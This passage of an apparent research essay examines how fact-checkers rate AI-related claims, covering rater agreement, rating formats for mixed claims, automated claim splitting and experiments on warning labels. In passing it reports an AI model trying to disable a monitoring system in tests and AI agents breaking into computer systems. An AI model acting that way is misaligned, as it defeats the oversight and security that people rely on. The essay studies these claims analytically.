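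All three gave the same rating to 49.3 percent of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0 percent, and all three differed on 8.7 percent. Pairs of fact-checkers therefore agreed about 63 percent of the time on average. This is close to the figures from published verdicts, but chance would have produced about 41 percent, so Fleiss' kappa, the version used for more than two raters, was only 0.38. The researchers discussed a trial batch of 20 articles with the fact-checkers and found "real, reasoned disagreements", so carelessness does not explain the result.

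Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed verdicts on popular news articles within about two days of publication, before most fact-checks appear. They hired panels of six professionals from leading national media organisations to rate each article "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine", and most articles received five ratings. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.42, which they call "quite low", though it was slightly higher than in similar studies. Conditions are similar in the first days of a viral AI story, when the company involved may not yet have published an account.

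Panels probably agree less than published fact-checks do because nobody has filtered out the hard cases. Allen's panel, for example, had to rate whatever Facebook's software picked. A newsroom can drop a claim it cannot settle, and a claim enters a comparison of published verdicts only if at least two newsrooms chose it, so the claims compared are likely to be easier than average. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) grouped fact-checks by the broader narrative they addressed and found that the narratives that several organisations covered at once were the most prominent and the easiest to debunk.

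The panels also judged whole articles. An article can contain a true report, a misleading headline and an unsupported conclusion. Each fact-checker had to decide which claim was central, so two who agreed about every sentence could still rate the article differently.

But isolating one claim does not guarantee agreement either. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of news reports written by AI, experts decided whether individual claims were factual. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39 on the main test set. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. In *Decide less, communicate more*, groups of five medical experts assessed the same claims using the same research abstracts, and agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to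 the task. That study covered only five claims, but it suggests that fact-checkers with the same evidence may still reach different verdicts.

### What to expect for claims about AI

Fact-checkers will probably agree most often on event claims about AI that someone made up. Lim found strong agreement on outright falsehoods, as did Markowitz and colleagues, and made-up event claims are similar. Most of the rulings on the 29 dead scientists also agreed with one another.

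Mixed claims are likely to produce more disagreement, because they tend to fall in the middle of a rating scale. Two fact-checkers could agree about every sentence of the invented port post but still rate it differently, one as False and the other as Partly False. Lee and colleagues would call this a difference of focus. On Meta's platforms, the post's reach could then depend on which fact-checker reviewed it first.

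*Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) provides the closest evidence for risk claims. It examined what three American fact-checkers had published about climate change, racism and the national debt, and found that they differed substantially in both the questions they asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the three agreed that climate change exists and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. The debt question resembles AI risk because it also concerns how much harm will follow from a trend that everyone can see. However, the study compared coverage of broad topics, so some of the disagreement may come from fact-checkers having examined different statements about the debt.

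These results may not apply to claims about AI. Lim blamed part of the disagreement on politicians who are deliberately ambiguous. People who post about AI are often vague too, but mostly because terms such as "rogue" and "escape" have no settled meaning. A fact-checker can fix that by stating a definition. Political claims may also be harder to rate than others. In Allen and colleagues' panel, the average correlation between fact-checkers' accuracy scores was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. Fact-checkers might therefore agree more about AI than the political studies suggest, although AI has also become a political subject.

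Agreement may also be less informative for claims about AI than for claims about politics. Several fact-checkers can test a claim about unemployment against different public records, but for an incident inside an AI company they may all depend on one source, as they did with the drone. Kappa doesn't show whether fact-checkers who agree used different sources or the same one.

Researchers could start measuring agreement on AI claims with existing data. Altuncu and colleagues' collection includes 2,977 claims that more than one organisation checked, and it keeps the separate verdicts so that others can compare them. Researchers would need to pick out the claims about AI and confirm by hand that each pair matches, and the sample would probably be small. The collection ends in early 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, and it leaves out Reuters and DW, which both ruled on AI stories, because Altuncu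 and colleagues could not download their articles. A panel study would be more informative. Several fact-checkers could rate the same mixed posts about AI twice, once as a whole and once claim by claim, which would show how much of their disagreement is about the facts and how much comes from having to choose a single rating.

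## Which rating formats suit a claim that is partly false and partly plausible?

A fact-checker can give a mixed claim a middle rating, such as Half True, or a split ruling, with a separate verdict for each part. A middle rating is short and easy for platforms to use, but it doesn't tell readers which part is false, which is what they most need to know when a story combines an invented incident with an open question about AI. Split rulings have problems too, and nobody appears to have tested them on claims about AI.

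### Where the port post would land

The port post described earlier makes three claims. The first, that the crane operators were locked out, is false. The second, that AI agents can take over computer systems without help, has been defensible since the July break-in at Hugging Face. The third, that an agent will black out a whole country, is a prediction that remains unresolved.

PolitiFact has six levels, from True down to Pants on Fire, which is for statements that are both false and ridiculous. Half True is for a partially accurate statement that omits important details or takes things out of context, and Mostly False is for one that has "an element of truth" but ignores critical facts. Both definitions fit a speaker who has left something out, but the person who wrote the port post added something that never happened. None of the six levels means "unknown", so a fact-checker has to either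 leave out the blackout prediction or treat it as already right or wrong. PolitiFact would probably rate only the sentence about the cranes and call it False, roughly as it did with the drone.

Snopes has more options, including Mixture, which it reserves for a claim with "significant elements of both truth and falsity" that no other rating would fairly describe, according to Snopes' *Mixture*. Snopes has also applied its Unproven rating, for inconclusive evidence, to questions about the future. Snopes' *Unproven* lists a March 2023 article on whether Donald Trump would be handcuffed at his arraignment. It also lists a mixed claim, that Disney and Apple were launching a headset with a "virtual Disney World". Snopes had confirmed the partnership and only the virtual park was uncertain, so "Unproven" understated the evidence for the partnership. Rating the port post Unproven would be too lenient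 on the lockout, as it would have been on the robot massacre.

Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* says that a rating applies only to the specific wording of the "Claim" line above it. A fact-checker who writes a narrow line about the cranes can therefore rate it False without ruling on anything else. People who read the line can tell what the rating covers, but they get no answer about the rest of the post.

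More categories do not always help. The Australian news agency AAP uses Mixture for claims that combine accurate information with significant errors, and Misleading for claims that are accurate in parts but present information incorrectly, out of context or incompletely. AAP FactCheck's *Verdicts* also lists Unproven. A careful fact-checker could defend any of these three ratings for the port post.

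The table matches five of Meta's six ratings, and their consequences, with versions of the port post. The sixth, True, is for posts with no inaccurate or misleading information.

| Rating | What Meta does | A version of the port post that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| False | Adds a notice and cuts reach sharply | The sentence about the cranes alone |
| Altered | Adds a notice and cuts reach sharply | An AI-generated video of the lockout, presented as real |
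| Partly False | Adds a notice and cuts reach less | The lockout among several accurate claims about AI agents |
| Missing Context | Adds a notice, generally without cutting reach | Figures on real crane failures, selected to imply that AI caused them |
| Satire | Adds fact-checkers' articles for context | A joke about the port that a reasonable reader might believe |

The full port post falls between False and Partly False. Meta allows Partly False for a mix of true and false key claims only if the false ones "do not predominate". The blackout prediction does not count as a true claim, because its outcome is still unknown. That leaves one defensible sentence and one invented one. A fact-checker could reasonably say the invented one predominates, since it is the reason people would share the post.

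Science Feedback, which asks scientists to review claims about climate and health, has the most suitable vocabulary of the organisations with a scale. It reserves "Inaccurate" for statements of fact and "Incorrect" for explanations and theories, and rates a claim without adequate backing "Unsupported". Science Feedback's *Process* describes a "verdict details" section that explains what is wrong with a claim, especially when it contains several sub-claims. One of the listed faults is "Overstates scientific confidence", which means presenting a conclusion as settled while real uncertainty remains. On this system the lockout would be "Inaccurate" and the blackout prediction "Unsupported", with a note that it overstates confidence. But the overall verdict is a single tag, and "Unsupported" is at the same low level of credibility as "Misleading", so a reader who notices only the tag's colour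 could not tell a claim that lacks evidence from one that distorts it.

Full Fact publishes no ratings of its own. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, ratings can be "reductive in certain contexts", and many claims are missing vital context rather than simply true or false. Full Fact summarises the claims and its conclusions at the top of each article, so it could list the port post's three claims with a conclusion for each without changing its format. But when it checks posts for Meta, it must choose one of Meta's ratings, like Meta's other fact-checkers.

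### What a middle category leaves out

A middle rating such as "Half True" works like an average. Suppose a fact-checker scores a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A post with one true claim and one invented claim averages 0.5, and so does a post with two claims that are each half right. Both would be rated "Half True", although readers should disbelieve one claim in the first post entirely and treat both claims in the second with some caution. An open forecast has no score because nobody knows whether it is true, so giving it 0.5 would wrongly suggest that half of it is correct.

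The fact-checker also has to decide how much each error matters. In *Decide less, communicate more*, medical experts considered a claim about pineapple juice as a remedy for sinus problems. Even after settling what the claim meant, one expert might see a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, while another might see a serious falsehood because people might rely on it as a quick fix. Fact-checkers who think AI is dangerous and those who think the danger is hype could disagree in the same way about the port post.

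Researchers who reuse middle ratings have interpreted them in opposite ways. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) sorted verdicts into true and false and counted both "mixture" and "unproven" as false. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) grouped Half True with the true statements, which raised the share of PolitiFact statements counted as true from 33 to 53 percent. A plausible warning about AI with an invented anecdote attached could therefore count as true in one dataset and false in another.

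Prose verdicts avoid this, but they are harder to count. Altuncu and colleagues kept "partially true", "misleading" and "unverifiable" as separate categories in their collection of fact-checks. They could match short verdicts to these categories by hand for 72,309 articles. For the other articles, about 46,000, they used a language model's predictions and manually reviewed the 1,564 with the lowest confidence.

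In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), two fact-checkers said that people understand one-word labels instantly. But one, who runs a Polish organisation, complained that labels "make reality much simpler than it is" and would rather have readers remember a short sentence, such as one saying that a claim goes against the most recent reports.

### Experiments on rating scales

The most direct experiment on format is *Correcting political and consumer misperceptions* (Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues, 2017). Participants read fact-checks from a fictitious organisation. Some saw only a written explanation, and others also saw a graphic scale showing how false the claim was. Overall, both formats corrected people's beliefs. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, the scale made the correction more effective for a misleading advertisement but made no difference for political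 claims. The experiment did not find the backlash some journalists had feared, in which a blunt graphic would annoy a politician's supporters and make them resist the correction.

Walter and colleagues' *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of 30 results on political misinformation with 20,963 participants, found that fact-checks moved beliefs toward accuracy by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a truth scale. This conflicts less with Amazeen and colleagues' experiment than it seems to, because the studies in a meta-analysis also differ in their topics and participants, so those with scales may have had weaker effects for other reasons. Amazeen and colleagues varied the scale itself, which is better evidence about its effect, but they tested only a few claims.

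The meta-analysis also found weaker effects when a fact-check refuted only part of a claim. A smaller overall change may be the correct response to a split ruling, because if only the lockout in the port post is false, readers should change their minds about the lockout and not about everything else. An experiment on mixed claims would have to measure belief in each part separately. Amazeen's experiment can't settle the matter, because its participants read about claims that were simply misleading.

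Researchers have also tested how many levels a scale should have. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) recruited about 600 Americans online to rate 180 political statements that professionals had already checked. Ten people rated each statement on a three-level scale, another ten on PolitiFact's six-level scale and another ten on a scale from 0 to 100. The averaged ratings agreed with the professionals' to a similar degree on all three scales, but people had more trouble with the 0-to-100 scale, where 22 percent failed the quality checks, compared with 12 percent on the three-level scale.

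On all three scales, average scores for neighbouring PolitiFact levels did not differ significantly, but merging the six levels into two clearly separated true from false. With only 20 statements per level, the sample might have missed a small difference between, for example, False and Mostly False. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a scale with more steps would help readers understand a mixed claim. Accuracy was also lower for statements in the middle, where mixed claims tend to fall.

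An earlier experiment by La Barbera and colleagues had more encouraging results, but many participants could have copied their answers from PolitiFact. People using PolitiFact's scale or one from 0 to 100 came close to the professional verdicts on average. About 73 percent of them had consulted PolitiFact's own website, according to *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021). Roitero and colleagues removed such pages from the search engine they provided.

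In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) asked for scores of the same 180 statements on overall truthfulness and, separately, on correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, informativeness and the speaker's trustworthiness. Average correctness scores closely followed those for overall truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.86 on the PolitiFact statements. Precision and neutrality scores followed overall truthfulness less closely, so they added information that a single score would lose. For instance, a forecast of an AI catastrophe might score well on neutrality but badly on precision.

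But individual raters agreed little more than they would by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.02 and 0.08 for every dimension. They also spent less than ten seconds on each extra score, compared with 85 seconds on the overall score, which required them to find a source. Separate dimensions would not solve the port post's main problem either, because a single correctness score for the whole post would still average the invented lockout with the defensible sentence about agents, so a fact-checker has to separate the claims before scoring them.

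A split ruling will often include a verdict of "unverifiable" or "not rated", and a small experiment suggests that people are less confident when they reach such verdicts. The 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) checked data-based claims in news articles, then rated their confidence in their conclusions. Average confidence was 6.6 out of 7 for claims they had verified and 6.3 for those they judged misleading, but 4.8 for those they judged unverifiable. Their lower confidence may be justified, but it is another reason for fact-checkers to explain why they have left a forecast unrated.

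### One rating for one claim

Fact-checkers can already rate each part of a claim separately with ClaimReview, a set of tags they add to an article's code so that search engines and researchers can find the verdict. Each entry identifies one claim, the organisation that checked it, and a rating, which can be a number, a phrase of the fact-checker's choice, or both. An article can carry several entries, so a fact-checker could tag the lockout as "Did not happen" and the blackout prediction as "Forecast, not rated".

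Google used to discourage fact-checkers from splitting a ruling into separate ratings. It displayed fact-check verdicts under links in its search results, but a page with more than one ClaimReview entry did not qualify for the standard single-verdict display. In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing these verdicts in ordinary searches, though it kept ClaimReview in Fact Check Explorer, a separate search tool used mostly by journalists and researchers. Fact-checkers therefore now have less to lose by splitting a ruling, but fewer members of the public will see any ClaimReview rating.

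### Splitting claims by software

Computer scientists have studied claim splitting mainly as a way to improve automatic fact-checking. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". One part states that the acquisitions took place, and the other gives the reason for them. *VeriTrail* rates the whole claim "Fully Supported" only if the evidence supports every part. This rule prevents a claim with a false part from getting that rating because another part is true, but when a claim fails, the overall verdict doesn't show which part lacked support.

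Splitting a claim into parts can help a great deal, but the gains are inconsistent. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting claims with numbers improved performance by 31.6 percent on a measure that gives every verdict category equal weight. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that earlier studies reached conflicting results, and proposes that splitting helps only when each part has matching evidence and a reliable verdict. Otherwise, an error in one part carries over into the verdict on the whole claim.

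In stories about AI, fact-checkers can easily overlook the need for evidence that matches each claim. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, is only weak evidence that AI agents can black out a country, because they would have to get into many systems and defeat the engineers trying to restore power. A fact-checker who puts the capability claim and the blackout prediction on one line will tend to use the break-in as evidence for both.

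Software also makes mistakes about where to divide a claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in an error analysis that its system tended to treat a statement with several parts as one unit, then accept all of it on evidence for only some of it. Software sometimes splits claims too much as well, which *WiCE* (2023) reports in four of 30 Wikipedia examples that researchers examined by hand.

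Splitting a story into too many statements can make it look more accurate than it is, as the drone story shows. Software could divide it into four statements: Colonel Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, he spoke at a summit in London, he described a simulation, and in that simulation a drone attacked its operator. Only the last is false, so a system that counted true statements would rate the story 75 percent accurate, even though the false statement is the only one that caused alarm.

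Even with good evidence, automatic systems do badly on the verdicts that mixed claims tend to need. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews results on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. In the second public competition using AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. For now, software could propose how to split an AI story into separate claims, but a person should decide whether the split makes sense and write the verdicts.

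### The drone ruling, split

Here is how a fact-checker writing in December 2026 could split the ruling on a post that presents the drone story as proof that armed AI will turn on its operators.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event:** in a US Air Force simulation, an AI drone attacked its operator | No evidence that it happened, and the source has withdrawn it | Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment. The Air Force denied running such a simulation. Outsiders cannot inspect its records | 2 June 2023 |
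| **Capability:** AI systems can act against the people supervising them in order to reach a goal | Partly shown, in software tests. Not shown for an armed drone | OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring system in 5 percent of test runs, after a firm instruction to pursue one goal. This was an attempt in an artificial scenario | December 2024 |
| **Risk:** armed AI drones will attack their operators | Not rated, because it is a forecast with no date or probability | Hamilton called the outcome plausible. A UN panel found that AI agents can set dangerous sub-goals of their own, but based this on a computer break-in | June 2023 and September 2026 |

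Unlike the sentence that PolitiFact rated, the event line mentions the simulation. Hamilton's view of the risk now appears beside the verdict, and the table shows that there is evidence besides his word. The event line is as firm as the evidence allows, and the other two lines don't weaken it.

The dates show which evidence each verdict depends on. A fact-checker could have written the event line on the day of Hamilton's correction. The capability line would have been different in June 2023, because OpenAI had not yet tested o1.

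### Objections to splitting

A table like this is far too long for a label under a post. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, concedes in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complex fact-check to "Half True" is subjective, but he calls the rating "a tremendous service" to people who may not want to read 1,000 words. That is a strong argument for a short verdict, but not for a middle category. The drone ruling fits into two sentences: "No evidence that this test took place. We did not rate the wider risk." A platform could display that as easily as "Missing Context". Meta's system does not allow it, so a fact-checker there still has to choose one rating and put the split ruling in the linked article.

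A more serious worry is that a split ruling could make a hoax seem more credible. PolitiFact faced this complaint about its old "Barely True" rating. When Selby announced that PolitiFact's Texas edition would replace it with "Mostly False", the announcement quoted a reader who objected to giving credit to "small elements of truth" in an overall deception. Another reader pointed out that "Barely True" still means true. The meta-analysis *Debunking*, with 6,878 participants, gives the worry some support. It found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to believe the misinformation. A line about what AI can really do might supply such reasons. For example, someone who reads that o1 tried to disable its monitoring may decide that the drone story was probably true.

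Putting the event first is unlikely to prevent this by itself. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021) found across four experiments that the arrangement of a correction made little difference. The content of the lines matters more. The capability line should rest on evidence that would exist even if the hoax had never circulated, and it should not describe the hoax as "based on" a real concern. Some stories, such as the robot massacre, need only one line and a plain "False", unless the post adds a risk claim, as the version with Elon Musk's voice did.

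Fact-checkers can also change how a story looks by choosing where to split it. Someone sympathetic to the drone story could make the ruling look balanced by adding a line reading "An Air Force officer described this test: True". A sceptic could leave out the capability line and let readers assume that the whole idea is fantasy. Fact-checkers can limit this by giving a claim its own line only when it needs different evidence from the others, and by quoting the words of the post that make the claim. Under that rule, Hamilton's description of the test belongs with the evidence for the event, not on its own line. Fact-checkers should also avoid adding up the lines into a score, since anyone could then change the result by dividing a claim more finely.

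A split ruling still leaves the fact-checker some discretion, particularly over claims that a post implies without stating. A person who shares the drone story with the comment "Literally, Skynet" may be predicting an AI uprising or joking. A fact-checker who gives the whole post one rating has to make the same judgement, but readers don't see it. In a split ruling, they can see which claims the fact-checker found in the post and object if one is missing.

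## What do warning labels do to what readers believe?

Warning labels make people less likely to believe and share the posts that carry them. The effect is moderate and fades over time, and a label works best when it plainly calls the post false. Labels can also change what people believe about content they did not address, which is called a spillover effect. Corrections usually change what people think happened but have little effect on their wider attitudes. Most of the experiments used political headlines, and none described here used a story about AI, so they give only indirect evidence about how a "False" label on an invented AI incident would affect concern about AI.

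### The direct effect

Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, across party lines and most other divisions. The size of these effects depends on the label's design and the content.

In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments, with 14,133 participants in total, to test whether people who distrust fact-checkers ignore their labels. Participants judged a mix of true and false news posts, either with warning labels on most of the false ones or with no labels. In 10 experiments they were asked how accurate the posts were, and in 11 they were asked about sharing them, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024).

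| | Fall in belief in false headlines | Fall in sharing of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those who most distrusted fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These reductions are relative, so if 30 percent of readers believed the invented port post, a label with the average effect would lower that to about 22 percent.

Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people who distrust fact-checkers still respond to warning labels. They may accept a verdict on one headline while remaining suspicious of fact-checkers in general, or trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. They may also worry about their reputation if others see them share a post marked as false, which could reduce sharing even among those who still believe the post. An earlier analysis by Martel, in *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, fits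 the reputation explanation. It found that trust in fact-checkers changed how much labels affected belief, but found no evidence that trust changed the labels' effect on sharing.

Some experiments find no benefit from warning labels. Zhang tested two kinds of Twitter label on a misleading post about immigration, and neither directly affected how credible people found it or whether they would share it. PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* describes an experiment in which the tags did not significantly reduce belief in election fraud among Trump supporters. Many people had already made up their minds about both subjects. A report of a new AI incident is probably easier to correct, because few readers will have heard of it, but a label may do little to change the mind of someone who has expected an AI takeover for years.

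Ecker and colleagues (2020) found substantial evidence that people who first met a false claim in a correction did not end up with stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. This is evidence against one version of a worry fact-checkers sometimes have, that a ruling on an obscure hoax will spread it.

The effect fades over time. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 American election. They used false claims that had actually circulated and PolitiFact's rulings on them, including the rating graphic, which give readers more than a short label does. The false claims raised belief by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fact-checks then lowered it by 10.5 points.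 About two thirds of the effect remained after a week, and half after more than two weeks. Other experiments they cite found less lasting effects, including one on Covid claims in which the effect did not last at all.

A label on an invented AI incident may need repeating. The story of the 29 dead scientists circulated for years, and someone who saw a correction in 2018 could easily have forgotten it by 2022. Even people who remember a correction may keep using the false information, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that giving people a detailed warning about the effect weakened it but did not remove it. A reader could know that Colonel Hamilton withdrew the drone story and still think of that drone when judging how safe military AI is.

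### "Disputed" and "Rated false"

For about a year from December 2016, Facebook put a "Disputed" tag on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared this tag with a firmer one. In May 2017 they showed 2,561 Americans nine political headlines, six of them false. Some participants saw "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" under four of the false headlines, others saw "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" under those four, and the rest saw no tags.

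Without a tag or any other warning, 29 percent of participants on average called a false headline somewhat or very accurate. A "Disputed" tag reduced this to 19 percent, and a "Rated false" tag reduced it to 16 percent. The difference between the tags was small but statistically clear in the average accuracy ratings. Clayton and colleagues suggest that "Disputed" may make readers think the platform is unsure whether to endorse the fact-check.

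Neither tag in Clayton and colleagues' study measurably reduced people's stated willingness to share the headlines, although Martel and Rand found that labels substantially reduced sharing. The results may differ because Clayton and colleagues also asked everyone to judge accuracy, and thinking about accuracy may change what people say they would share.

All the tagged headlines in this experiment were false, so the tag that lowered belief more was the better one. That reasoning does not apply to unresolved claims. Experts dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the evidence may support only a smaller drop in belief. "Disputed" would be a fairly accurate label for the blackout prediction, but not for the port lockout, which was invented.

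These results do not show how readers understand "Missing Context", "Unverified" or "Unproven". Since "Disputed" lowers belief less than "False" does, these vaguer labels should too. Unlike "Disputed", "Missing Context" could also mislead readers into thinking that an event happened, because people normally add context to real events. A reader who saw Reuters' "Missing context" rating on the drone story might conclude that the test took place and that the headline left out some details. An experiment on this label would have to ask people what they think happened as well as how accurate they find the post.

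How an explanation is phrased may matter less than how firm the verdict is. *Does wording matter?* compared two ways of phrasing fact-checks of political claims. People remembered for a week which claims were true, began to forget by the third week, and forgot at about the same rate whichever phrasing they had read.

Who issues the label may matter too. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or an AI system did.

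### Posts without a label

If a platform labels some false posts, readers may assume that posts without a label have passed a check, even if nobody has checked them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and showed that it can arise even when readers reason rationally.

A simplified version of their model shows how. Suppose fact-checkers never make mistakes and label every false story they check. If a reader thinks a story has a probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers check a share c of all stories, the absence of a label should change the reader's estimate to:

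P(true, given no label) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

How much a missing warning label affects belief depends on how much checking readers think is going on. A reader might think an AI story is 40 percent likely to be true before noticing that it has no warning label. If the reader believes fact-checkers examine three quarters of all stories, the missing label should raise the estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 73 percent. If the reader believes they examine one story in a hundred, the estimate should rise only to 40.2 percent.

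In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "Disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. People who saw no tags gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the group that saw tags, the average was 0.187 for tagged headlines and slightly higher than in the no-tag group, at 0.229, for untagged false ones.

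In the second experiment, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning label was a red "FALSE" stamp, and one group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. The table gives the proportion of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps used | Only "FALSE" stamps used | Both stamps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
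| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, people became more willing to share the unstamped ones, whether true or false. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect, but it also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines. That would be a problem for AI stories, because fact-checkers often take a long time to confirm a genuine incident, and until they did, people would be less willing to share true reports of it than they are now.

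Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase overall belief in false news if fact-checkers label less than a third of it. The threshold is a quarter if the implied truth effect is exactly a third of the size of the direct effect. In that case, labeling one of every four false posts would lower belief in that post by three units and raise belief in each of the other three by one unit, so the effects would cancel. Platforms would probably label too few posts to reach either threshold. However, the calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when labels are rare, and the formula above suggests it should shrink. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge this. They had also told participants in the second experiment that Snopes had checked 75 percent of the headlines, far more than anyone checks on a real platform.

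Clayton and colleagues tested for the same effect and found no statistically significant increase in belief. On a four-point scale, belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points when other headlines were tagged "Disputed" and by 0.04 points when others were tagged "Rated false". This is weak evidence against the implied truth effect, because the increases were about as large as the one Pennycook reported in an earlier version of his work, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

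The implied truth effect could make AI claims that fact-checkers don't rate seem more credible. If the port post gets a label, Meta's software would probably miss a reworded version about a crane in another city, and that version might look slightly more credible than before. A post that contains only the blackout prediction, which fact-checkers usually decline to rate, might also gain credibility because a reader could take the lack of a label as approval.

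### Doubt about true reports

Warnings can also make readers doubt true headlines. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a general message about misleading articles, modelled on one Facebook had placed at the top of its news feed. The message lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and that of true headlines by 0.12 points. Both effects were small, but people who read the message became no better at telling true headlines from false. Tags on particular headlines did not lower belief in true ones.

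Fact-checks may sometimes lower belief in true statements as well as false ones. In 2022, researchers showed more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation, or news coverage of the problem. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts lowered belief in both. Fact-checks in the United States had the best balance between the two effects. One version, which stressed who had made the false claim, lowered belief in false statements by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale and in true statements by about 0.11. Another, which stressed the claim itself, significantly affected belief in true statements in Poland but not in the United States. None of the effects was significant in Hong Kong, and all of those in the United States had disappeared a week later.

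A drop of 0.11 points may still matter because people see far more true news than false news, so even a small loss of belief affects many more stories. The drop is less worrying because it is short-lived, unless people see such messages every week.

A warning does more direct damage when it is wrong. In a 2017 experiment, 434 Americans watched a short video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Some then saw a warning that parts of the article were inaccurate. When the article was entirely accurate, the warning made people less able to recognise what they had seen in the video, by about 8 percentage points on one set of questions and about 5 points on another, though the second drop was not statistically significant. People who saw the warning also found the article less credible. They still did better than participants who had read only a vague article, so the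 false warning removed part of the benefit of accurate reporting.

This is a reason to be cautious when rating AI incidents that sound like hoaxes. If a fact-checker had labelled the Hugging Face break-in "False" in its first days, some readers would probably have rejected accurate details about it, and they might not have accepted all of them again after a correction.

### Facts and attitudes

People often accept a correction without changing the opinion that the false claim seemed to support. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues report two experiments they ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In the first, participants read an article about Donald Trump's convention speech, which described rising crime. Some versions added official statistics showing a long decline, and some of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing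 them. In the second, on the night of a televised debate, participants saw a correction of a claim about jobs in Michigan and Ohio.

The fact-checks made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even after the chairman's denial. They had no measurable effect on attitudes towards Trump. Coppock and colleagues found the same pattern four years later. Fact-checks moved feelings about the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, and so did the false claims.

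This isn't necessarily stubbornness. Someone who supports a candidate because of tax policy has little reason to switch after learning that the candidate was wrong about crime. Likewise, learning that the port story was invented should not remove a worry about AI that rests on published test results.

Nyhan and colleagues also discuss research in which Democrats and Republicans updated their beliefs about the Iraq war fairly accurately but interpreted the facts differently. Readers of a fact-check about AI could do the same. Two readers might both accept that the Air Force never ran the drone test, but one might conclude that fears about AI are based on fantasies and the other that the Air Force should run such a test soon.

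Attitudes to a politician are an imperfect guide to attitudes to a technology. Most voters had firm views of Trump by the autumn of 2016, while many people's views about AI risk are probably easier to change. Attitudes towards vaccines are a closer comparison because they concern a possible harm. Coppock and colleagues cite a study in ten countries that found no evidence that false claims about Covid, or corrections of them, changed these attitudes.

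### What a "False" label might do to concern about AI

Experiments on politicians and vaccines suggest that one label on one invented incident probably does little to change general concern about AI. They also suggest that the incident itself would have done little to raise that concern. The two errors described at the start, dismissing the danger because the story was false and continuing to treat the story as evidence, may therefore be smaller for a single post than they first appear.

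A label's effects could be larger on a specific belief than on a general feeling that AI is dangerous. The port post supports the idea that AI agents can take over computer systems much more directly than it supports that general feeling, and it states the idea in the same few lines as the invented event, under the same label. In the political experiments, each label or fact-check addressed a false claim, and nobody measured belief in a defensible claim within the same post.

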